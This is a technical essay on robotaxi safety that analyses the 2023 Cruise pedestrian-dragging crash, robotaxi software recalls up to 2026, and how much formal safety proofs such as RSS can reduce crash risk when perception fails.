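On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it for 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

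Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed their findings with a California regulator. Exponent's part is heavily redacted, and Stanford CIS (2024), the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the firm is known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, who also worked on the limits of RSS, pieced together a fuller timeline from the two parts. The main events, according to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, were these:

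| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The car is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car is moving at 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, and from then on recognizes her only now and then |
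| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 metres in front of it |
| −0.41 | The car's collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Koopman criticizes the car for speeding up the whole time she was in its lane, which California's traffic law arguably forbids. RSS would probably have allowed the acceleration. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was at least 17 metres away when she left the lane, and it needed only 9.4 metres to stop by the RSS formula. Proving that the car can always stop in time therefore doesn't show that it drives as cautiously as the law requires.

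RSS gives no guarantee for the first impact, even with a perfect object list. It models pedestrians as walking or running and has no rule for one whom another car throws into the lane. The assumption that failed at this moment was about how other road users can move, not about perception. When the woman landed in the lane, the safe distance was about 15 metres, more than twice the actual gap. With the example's half-second response time and braking at 8 m/s², a car would still have hit her at about 12 mph.

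The Cruise car might have done better if it had reacted to events in the next lane. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman replies that physics did not prevent the car from stopping. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane would have avoided contact completely, though this leaves the software no time to react. But the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the place where it later struck her. By the RSS formula, the car needed 14 metres to stop. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is reasonable, since it assumes that they take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman has the better argument for a computer that was tracking both the Nissan and the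 pedestrian.

The car's object list got worse after the Nissan hit her, because the software identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently and didn't track her accurately. An RSS-type check using this list would have had little basis for braking until she was directly in front of the car. The car braked because it detected occupied space ahead, without identifying what occupied it. A simple detector for solid objects can therefore work when classification has failed, though here it triggered braking so late that the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

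### The decision to drive on

The dragging that followed is the clearest case of a safety rule failing because of a wrong object list. Cruise had programmed its cars to stop and stay in place after some types of collision and to pull over out of traffic after others. The software detected this collision but misclassified it as a side impact. According to Exponent, the lidar sensors used for this judgement could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The object list therefore gave the wrong position, and the car pulled over.

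A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the car moved forward at up to 7.7 mph to find a better spot. It stopped only because the woman's body made one of its wheels turn at a different speed from the others, which the software misclassified as a mechanical problem. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

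If the list had contained her true position, the distance to the nearest pedestrian would have been zero, and any rule of the kind that researchers have proved would have kept the car from moving. But her listed position left the way ahead clear, so a verified planner would have dragged her while obeying its rules. Its proof wouldn't have applied even with the correct position, because the theorems about robots and RSS assume that the vehicle still has room to stop at the start. They guarantee nothing about what the vehicle does after a collision.

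Exponent found that the car's difficulty classifying the pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian, so the dragging was caused by an error in position. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which means the car acted as programmed but relied on incorrect perception.

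A different rule could have worked with the information the car had. It had detected that it hit something other than a vehicle. A rule to stay put after any such impact until a person had checked would not have required knowing where the object was. Koopman similarly argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff. They connected to it within five seconds, but it set off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The drawback of such a rule is that cars would sometimes block traffic after harmless bumps.

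California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 copies of its collision detection software. Cruise says the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the company could easily have driven several times as far without discovering the flaw. NHTSA had been investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and it closed the investigation because of the recall.

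### Closed lanes and smoke in 2026

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. No check on distances to other road users would catch this error. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports several such cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. The cars drove past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

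Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem. But a few days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the incidents behind that decision. Three robotaxis had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, for intersections where a person directs traffic.

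In the RSS paper's terms, mistaking a closed lane for an open one is an error of meaning, like reading a red light as green. The software can make this error even if the sensors detect every cone and sign and all the measured distances are correct. If the software believes the lane is open, RSS requires only that the car keep a safe distance from the objects in front of it, so a verified planner would also have driven into the construction zone.

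It would still have protected workers and parked machinery there, as long as they were on the list and the car detected them early enough. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), the safe distance from a stationary truck is about 127 metres. A car can usually detect a truck that far away on an ordinary freeway, but construction zones have barriers and tight bends that can block its view, and people work close to traffic because they trust that the lane is closed.

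Smoke is closer to the simple case of a sensor that can't see. In July 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). As with fog, a verified planner could choose a suitable speed only if perception marked the smoke as space it couldn't see through.

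## How often perception is the cause in crash, recall and disengagement records

Five crashes are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. In larger sets of records, perception is one of the leading causes, but companies blame prediction and planning at least as often.

### What each kind of record can show

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (NHTSA, *Summary Report*, 2022). These reports describe what happened but rarely explain why. For example, *Report 30270-7794* (Platform Aeronaut's copy) describes a Waymo robotaxi that hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alleyway at 8 mph in May 2024, but nothing in the description indicates that perception was the cause.

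The recall filing that NHTSA published a month later, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), gave the reason. Waymo's perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", and the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) objected that Waymo still had not explained how such a score got through reviews, simulation and road testing.

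Recall filings come closest to stating a cause, but companies write them about their own software. The form has a field for the cause, which companies left blank or marked "not reported" in at least ten of the 19 recalls below. Waymo did so in all six of its filings from February 2024 to July 2026. Where the field is blank or marked "not reported", the only evidence of the cause is the company's description of the defect.

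California's disengagement reports cover occasions when a test driver took over or the software gave up control. They include many failures that never led to a crash. Developers also publish crash rates for their fleets, which show how safe the cars are overall but not which part of the software failed.

### Nineteen recalls

Companies filed at least 19 US recalls of self-driving software between March 2022 and November 2026. Some of the recalled cars were test vehicles with a human operator on board. In the table, "planning" means deciding what the car should do.

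| Filed | Company | Vehicles | Fault the company described | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Pony.ai | 3 | A rounding error made a location check shut the system down | Other |
| August 2022 | Cruise | 80 | Mispredicted an oncoming car during a left turn and braked | Prediction |
| April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus | Prediction |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Took a collision with a pedestrian for a side impact | Perception |
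| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Mispredicted the movement of a towed pickup | Prediction |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Gave a pole a low damage score; map lacked a road edge | Perception and mapping |
| August 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Braked unexpectedly with road users close behind | Perception, prediction and planning |
| March 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Braked needlessly hard near cyclists and motorcyclists | Prediction and planning |
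| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Mispredicted a car edging out of a driveway | Prediction |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Perception or planning |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Could lose track of a person lying beside the car | Perception |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus was still stopped | Prediction and planning |
| December 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines near junctions | Perception and planning |
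| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Planning |
| July 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| July 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | Perception |
| August 2026 | Avride | 223 | Moved sideways without yielding or keeping a safe margin | Planning |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Perception and planning |
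| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Unclear |

Perception is the only cause in three of the 19 recalls, or 16 percent. In six more it is one of several causes or one of two possible causes, which brings the share involving or possibly involving perception to 47 percent. That share rises to 53 percent if the robotaxis also misread the police hand signals. Eight recalls involve prediction or planning but not perception.

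A software recall usually covers every car that ran the software, so the number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects the growth of the fleets, not how serious the fault was. The five Zoox recalls add up to 1,235 vehicles, the same total as in *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls*, but this counts many cars more than once.

### What went wrong in each group

Two of the four recalls attributed to prediction alone followed the collisions with the bus and the towed pickup. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a Zoox robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph as another car slowly pulled out of a driveway and then stopped. Zoox says its software could be wrongly confident that such a car would keep going, plan a path on that basis, and be unable to avoid a collision.

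The fourth, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), involves a safety override. A Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane. Cruise's "reflexive planner", a feature for avoiding severe crashes, predicted that the other car would turn into the Cruise car's path and braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the stopped Cruise car near the rear. Cruise reports one such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type, and the police put most of the blame on the speeding driver. But the case shows that a safety layer that relies on predictions can contribute to a crash when a prediction is wrong.

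Each recall for perception alone is based on one known event. In the first, the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the second, in which someone on an electric scooter ran into a stationary robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. At speeds below half a metre per second, the software could stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to the car. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the third, in which an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away.

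Planning can fail even when perception works. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a robotaxi that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The school bus recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to a new method of predicting what other road users intend. Robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were in its way and set off while its lights were still flashing. A safe-distance rule would not have corrected either decision, because RSS has no rule about floodwater and a car can pass a school bus illegally while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

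Recalls with mixed causes are harder to classify. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how its software detected the object or how it responded, without saying which applied to each collision. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox lists several causes for the 62 needless lane-line crossings it found, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, sudden route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction.

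Pony.ai's fault belongs to none of these stages. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a wrong location and shut the driving system down. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car hit a street sign. The Isabelle proof by Rizaldi and colleagues covers rounding errors only in the planner's calculations, so it would not have covered a separate check that could switch the planner off.

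### Avride's lane changes

Avride's recall is the clearest example of a fault that a distance check addresses directly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company says its test cars could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping an adequate margin. This could happen too suddenly for the human operator to prevent a collision.

The second RSS rule forbids this. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is about to move in front of one travelling at 20 metres per second in the next lane. With the values from the main RSS example, the car behind needs a gap of 51.3 metres. If the gap is 20 metres, an RSS check would block the lane change, regardless of the planner's confidence.

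Avride's remedy works similarly. Software updates between January and March 2026 limited sideways manoeuvres and prevented lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Avride doesn't mention RSS or a proof, and the new limits still depend on perception.

The stated cause is that in certain scenarios the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This wording is vague and doesn't rule out that the cars sometimes failed to detect the other vehicle. A planning fault is still the more natural reading, because the defect is a failure to yield and the remedy restricts manoeuvres instead of improving detection.

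NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and Avride filed the recall in August. Avride says the investigation was based on 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, while NHTSA's opening document lists 16 crashes, one with an injury. Not all of these were lane-change crashes, so neither number measures how often this fault occurred.

### Disengagements in California

The best-known evidence that perception is the main problem comes from an early study of test cars. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues analyzed reports that 12 companies had filed in California, covering 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles. They sorted the companies' written explanations into categories:

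| Category | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Perception, such as failing to detect a traffic light or lane marking correctly | About 44% |
| Planning and control, such as a poor choice of path | About 20% |
| Everything else, mostly faults in computer hardware and software | About 36% |

Perception was the largest category, more than twice the size of planning, but it accounted for less than half of the total. The data come from the years before any company ran a driverless taxi service. The study is useful as history but a poor guide to today's cars, because both detectors and planners have changed greatly since then.

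Disengagements also differ from crashes in a way that could bias the shares attributed to perception in either direction. A driver who takes over because a car is drifting towards a parked truck may not know whether the software missed the truck or planned badly. If the software gives up control because it can't find the lane markings, the company records a perception problem, but the software detected that failure itself. If it misses a pedestrian, there is a disengagement only if the driver reacts.

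Developers, unlike outsiders, can compare these records with sensor logs. Avride, for example, reviewed its crashes together with disengagements and near misses before deciding to file its recall.

### Crashes in which someone else hits the car

Most serious crashes involving driverless cars don't begin with an error by the car. Kai Williams, in *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* (2025), examined 45 of the most serious crashes that Waymo reported over about six months of 2025. The robotaxi was standing still in 24 of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in seven others, for a combined 69 percent.

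A rear-end collision can involve a fault in the car in front. NHTSA investigated needless hard braking by Zoox cars and found it contributed to four collisions with cyclists, motorcyclists or other vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox didn't have to report the fourth under the crash-reporting order, so it wouldn't appear in even a complete count of those reports.

In one of these cases, according to Zoox, a test car braked hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. The company told NHTSA that it didn't consider the braking a defect, because the situation was rare and the harm minor, but it filed a recall anyway. *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* lists 258 vehicles in the recall.

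Cruise's recall for unexpected braking, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), also followed rear-end collisions, including three in NHTSA's initial reports. Cruise lists three possible triggers: a wrong prediction of the path of somebody close behind, less precise sensor readings because that person was so close, and a mistaken response to a supposed danger ahead. A ghost object could cause the last. All three would look like the following driver's mistake in a database that records only who hit whom.

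### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash rates are well below those of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying in December 2025 that its cars have "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". That is a reduction of about 92 percent, but the statement did not include the mileage or method behind the figure.

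*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers, most of them at Waymo, used police-reported crashes for the human drivers and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. Per mile, the driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

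These rates include crashes that other people caused, so they don't depend on judgments about fault. They also put an upper bound on the harm from all of Waymo's errors combined. A 92 percent reduction would be hard to explain if its cars regularly overlooked pedestrians in their path. But the rates don't show how much of the remaining harm comes from perception and how much from planning. They apply to a fleet with several kinds of sensors and years of development, not to driverless cars in general.

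### Why nobody can give a firm percentage

There is no standard definition of a perception failure. In Waymo's utility pole crash, for example, the perception system detected the pole and misjudged only how much damage hitting it would do. If the object list had the pole in the right place, a distance check that treated every object as solid would have stopped the car. Waymo attributed the crash to perception in its filing, but the assumption of correct perception may have held well enough for such a check to work.

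A single crash can also have several necessary causes. Waymo lists four conditions for the pole collision: the missing road edge on the map, the low damage score, a path that led through the pole, and no other object nearby that the car would have avoided. Fixing any of the first three could have prevented the crash. An analyst could assign the crash to mapping, perception or planning. If the analyst counts it under all three, the percentages of crashes assigned to each cause add up to more than 100.

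Companies may also diagnose their own faults incorrectly or incompletely. Waymo attributed its school bus problem to one software change and finished correcting it on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The software change probably caused some of the incidents, but it can't account for all of them.

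In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. On one night in May, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated its software in June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again, and days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California's freeway ban came that month. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes and a separate one for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record repeats a figure of 3,871, which matches the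 earlier recall.

The division into stages is becoming less useful for jointly trained driving models like Waymo's. If such a model drives between two cones, it may have represented the cones badly or given them too little weight, and even its developers may struggle to tell which. A pure end-to-end system with no object list may have no separate perception error to find.

Counting recalls also gives each fault the same weight, whether it appeared once or 62 times. The three recalls for perception alone are based on three known events in total, while Waymo's barrier recall covers 16 collisions, and perception may have been involved in all of them or none. The sample is also small. Even if the 19 recalls were a random sample of all serious faults, finding perception in nine of them would be compatible with a true share from about 25 to 70 percent.

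The evidence suggests that perception accounts for between about one in six and one in two of the faults that led to a recall. The lower figure counts perception alone, and the higher one counts every case in which it may have contributed. The 44 percent from the early disengagement reports falls inside that range. Perception's share of serious crashes, whatever their cause, is probably below a third, since most of those that Williams examined involved a stationary robotaxi or one that another vehicle hit from behind. The share could be higher only if many of the rear-end collisions happened because the robotaxi braked for objects that weren't there.

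## How much a conditional guarantee says about crash risk

We can't determine from crash and recall records what share of crashes planning causes, but we can calculate how much a proof would reduce crash risk for any given share. The calculations below count only "caused crashes", those for which the car is responsible in the RSS sense.

### The calculation

Let A mean that all the assumptions of a proof hold during a given hour of driving. The object list is accurate enough, the brakes work as well as the model says, and so on. The probability that the car causes a crash in that hour is

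P(crash) = P(A fails) · P(crash | A fails) + P(A holds) · P(crash | A holds),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The proof sets the last factor to zero, which leaves only the first term.

Suppose the assumptions fail in one hour out of 1,000, and the car causes a crash in one out of every 125 of those hours. The car then causes eight crashes per million hours, even though its proof has no errors. To get down to one crash per billion hours by reducing only how often the assumptions fail, the company would have to limit those failures to one hour in eight million.

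*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the same split to explain how certification works for aircraft software. Software without faults never fails, so the risk of failure is the probability that the software has a fault times the probability that it fails if it has one. If certifiers are 99 percent sure that the software has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99 percent, however many flights it controls.

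Perception has no such lower bound, because a system that has produced accurate object lists for a year can still omit a pedestrian the next day, whereas fault-free software stays fault-free. A fleet that causes an average of eight crashes per million hours has about a one-in-3,000 chance of driving a million hours without causing any.

### The most a perfect planner can remove

Suppose that before the company verified its planner, the car caused ten crashes per million hours, and planning faults were behind a fifth of them:

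| Change | Planning | Perception | Brakes and road surface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Perfect planner | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Half as many perception errors | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Both | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The perfect planner removes a fifth of the crashes. In general, if planning faults cause a share s of the crashes a car causes, eliminating them divides the crash rate by 1/(1 − s), which is 1.25 in this example. A better planner could make the car ten times safer only if planning faults caused at least 90 percent of those crashes.

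A real proof will usually achieve less than this, because it covers only some planning faults. A proof about safe distances, for example, doesn't rule out driving into floodwater. If the proof doesn't cover one of the two planning crashes in the table, the total falls only to nine.

The share s should include every crash that a better plan would have prevented given the same object list. Some crashes then count towards both planning and perception. Uber's crash in Tempe may be one of them, since the software misjudged the pedestrian's path and then delayed braking by a second.

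### Benefits beyond the planner's share

The table assumes that a perception error is as likely to end in a crash with a verified planner as without one. A verified planner can make a crash less likely if it keeps longer distances. In the main RSS example, a car following at the safe distance of 40.4 metres could brake hard and still stop in time after perception had lost the front car for one second. With a gap of 20 metres, the same error and the same braking end in a collision at a relative speed of 54 km/h. An unverified planner that kept the longer gap would also avoid the crash, but engineers with a proof know how long the gap has to be.

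Like perception contracts, a proof also helps the perception team identify which errors matter. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test their constraints on sensing and perception, and state which starting conditions a guarantee depends on.

The third benefit is that a company can change its planner without repeating all its road tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think it would otherwise have to repeat them. The proof still applies if an unchanged, verified safety check limits whatever the new planner proposes. The evidence about perception also remains largely valid because it came from recordings. But the new planner might drive closer to parked vans, where perception makes more dangerous errors, so the company still needs some new road tests.

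In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much such prior evidence can reduce the road testing needed. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires an assessor to state only the beliefs they can justify. It then takes the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those statements and updates it with the test results.

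In one example, an assessor wants to be 95 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A standard statistical test requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

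To reach 95 percent confidence, a test must provide much stronger evidence if confidence starts at 10 percent than if it starts at 90 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. Going from 10 to 95 percent raises them from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of the software after the old one has completed its 69 million miles:

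| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car is a hundred times safer than humans, only a fairly weak belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one. A proof that covers both versions can strengthen that belief and so reduce the required mileage by tens of millions of miles.

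However, the confidence has to apply to the whole car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from verified safety subsystems that are much simpler than the rest of the software. But if such a subsystem uses the same object list as the planner, its proof is a poor reason to be 90 percent confident in the car's fatality rate.

### Needless braking and blame

A safety check can also add crashes. Suppose the check in the earlier example prevents the two planning crashes per million hours, but also brakes hard for ghost objects 300 times in the same period, and the driver behind hits the car in one of every 100 cases. That adds three crashes. Under RSS, the drivers behind are responsible for these, so the number of crashes attributed to the car falls from ten to eight, while the total rises from ten to eleven.

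To find out whether this is happening, a company has to count missed dangers and needless interventions separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyze a safety monitor that either allows a planned motion or intervenes. They show that when records list failures without their type, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

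Needless interventions are also hard to recognize. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad suggest that analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but the answer depends on the model they use.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that blame is the wrong measure. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi detects them in time to stop but doesn't stop, Koopman would count the crash against the robotaxi. The fifth RSS rule, on preventing avoidable crashes, comes close to this standard. But the best-known guarantee, that the car never causes a crash, doesn't measure how many crashes the car could have avoided but didn't.

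Koopman also warns that an average can hide who gets hurt. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings. The example is deliberately extreme, but a milder version could occur with a formally verified planner. The proof doesn't rule out crashes caused by perception errors, and those may disproportionately harm the people the detector is worst at recognizing, such as wheelchair users if they were missing from its training data.

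### A component that is "possibly perfect"

The calculation so far assumes that the proof is correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out what one can claim if the proof may be wrong. Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have no design faults.

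As with sensor voting, engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems, because both may fail in the same difficult situations. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for the simple system:

1. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the probability that the simple system B has any fault that could ever make it fail.
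2. If B has no such fault, the plant shuts down safely whatever A does.
3. If B has one, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B has a fault depends on how engineers built it, not on the present emergency, so a failure of A doesn't change p_B.
5. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A · p_B.

Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect", meaning that there is some probability that it never fails in a way that matters. A formal proof raises that probability but doesn't make it 100 percent, because the specification may be wrong. For example, Selvaraj and colleagues produced a valid proof in KeYmaera X for a controller that was unsafe. For simple, carefully checked software, Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible.

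They add a term C for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, and C is one in 100,000. The bound is

1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/100) = 2/100,000.

Half of this comes from the common causes. A better proof for B could at most remove the other half.

A driving safety check is closer to a second design in their paper, in which a complex system does the work and a simple monitor steps in when it detects danger. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then at most

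M + F · p_B,

where F is the failure rate of the complex system, p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in whatever the two share, such as sensors.

Suppose a planner without a check would cause 20 crashes per million hours, and errors in the object list that it shares with the check cause another eight:

| Safety check | Probability that the check is imperfect | Bound on caused crashes per million hours |
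|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 |
| Carefully tested | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 1 in 1,000 | 8.02 |
| Verified with even greater care | 1 in 100,000 | 8.0002 |

This lets a company claim a numerical bound without knowing how the planner's faults relate to the check's. It also shows that more proof stops being useful after the first. The tested check already prevents most of the planner's crashes, the first proof brings the bound close to eight, and only better perception can lower it further.

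Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to keep M small. That expectation is realistic for an aircraft fuel gauge but much less so for a car whose planner and safety check use the same object list.

They also describe a monitor that worked as specified and made an emergency worse. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. Its monitoring system classified such readings as implausible, flagged a failed data connection, and reset it. The pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover the aircraft. A safety check that brakes hard for an object that isn't there fails in a similar way, because it responds correctly to false data.

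### Where a missed hazard matters most

The probability that a perception error leads to a crash is an average over all roads and speeds. Popov, Strigini and colleagues separate some of these conditions in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). Their model has eight states, defined by whether the simulated car is on an open stretch of road or in an intersection, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves between these states. Crashes in the fast states count as serious and those in the slow states as minor.

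In the first set of experiments, the driving policy never fails if perception detects a hazard immediately, so the car in effect has a perfect planner. Perception initially misses a hazard with a probability of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, either in all hazardous states or in only one.

At the same probability of error, perception errors did the most harm in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through them. At low speed, errors mattered more in intersections than between them. One likely reason fast driving between intersections ranked first is that hazards are more common there. In the recordings, cars began to brake 2,870 times during fast driving between intersections, but only twice during fast driving through them. Popov and colleagues conclude that a developer with these results should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

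If perception missed one hazard in 1,000 in every hazardous state, the chance of a serious crash within 9,100 hours was about 0.1 percent, and that of a minor one was about 0.12 percent. Making perception errors ten times rarer reduced both chances about tenfold.

In a second set of experiments, perception was perfect and the driving policy could fail instead. The chance of a serious crash rose to as much as 1.2 percent. This increase doesn't show that planning causes more crashes than perception in a real car, because the model treats perception failure as a probability per hazard and policy failure as a rate over time, and the researchers had to assume both values.

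The first experiments also idealize perception by assuming that the car eventually detects every hazard and that no crash happens before it does. This excludes pedestrians whom the car never detects. Popov and colleagues consider even their higher error probability very optimistic. The ranking of road conditions is more useful than the crash probabilities. It may differ for a city with many pedestrians, though, because the recordings come from multi-lane roads and the hazards are mostly other vehicles.

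### An argument about "provably safe" cars

The word "proved" can give people more confidence than a theorem supports. David Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, on the discussion site LessWrong, led to an argument about this. Manheim wanted to show that proofs can help with AI systems in the physical world, and proposed building a car's safety case in layers. Engineers would start with a verified operating-system kernel, add verified code that keeps a neural network's driving within the RSS rules, and use ordinary reliability analysis to bound the sensors' failure rate.

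The original post said that if all cars follow the rules, "those cars will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Another commenter called this a total misrepresentation of RSS, because a car could take longer to brake than predicted on a slippery road, or its software could misread the road layout even with accurate sensors. The commenter also objected that RSS didn't cover pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the RSS paper does, and the commenter replied that it assumes pedestrians follow RSS too, which real pedestrians don't.

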